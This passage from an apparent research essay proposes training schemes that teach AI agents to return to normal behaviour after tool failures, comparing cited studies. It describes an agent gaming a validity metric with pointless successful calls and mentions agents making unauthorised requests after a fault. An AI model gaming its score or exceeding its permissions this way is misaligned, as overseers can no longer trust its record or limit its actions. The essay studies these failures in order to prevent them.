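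This should slow the build-up of failures in an agent's record, but it doesn't teach the agent when to stop. An agent with five failed calls out of ten can raise its share of valid calls from 50 to 75 per cent by making ten pointless calls that work. A harmful call also counts as valid if the tool executes it. And a sensible retry during a short outage counts against the agent, which could discourage patience.

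### Training for the return of feedback

A training equivalent of anti-windup would expose agents to broken feedback, label which faults they could recover from, and score how they behave once feedback returns. Existing work covers the first two better than the third.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to produce labels automatically, although it uses them only for evaluation. Several strong models solve a task, and the researchers identify the tools that the successful runs depended on. Removing those tools creates an impossible version to pair with the original. For temporary faults, a simulator can record when each fault will clear. This is more reliable than PALADIN's method of judging by the type of error, because the fault behind a "service unavailable" message might last for a second or a week.

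PALADIN comes closest to training on the return of feedback, because its training examples continue after the failed call. However, it rewards recovery from the error and not a return to normal effort and caution. Chen and colleagues removed barriers after a handover, and Kraishan let tools work again after a single fault, but both studies tested agents without training them. None of the three trained an agent with a score for carry-over, though laboratories may have done so without publishing it.

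Training could use episodes with two tasks, where a tool fails for between 1 and 60 steps during the first task and works normally during the second. The trainer compares the agent's behaviour on the second task with its behaviour on the same task when no fault came before it, and penalises extra duplicate calls, unauthorised requests or needless avoidance of the repaired tool. If the penalty applied only to the first task, the agent could learn to behave well during a fault without learning to return to normal afterwards.

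The length of the block has to vary unpredictably, because if every temporary fault cleared on the third try, the agent would learn to try three times. The repair also shouldn't depend on how hard the agent tries, since rats kept producing extinction bursts when those bursts restored their access to food. Some episodes should involve a colleague who never replies, because an agent trained only on error messages would have no practice with silence.
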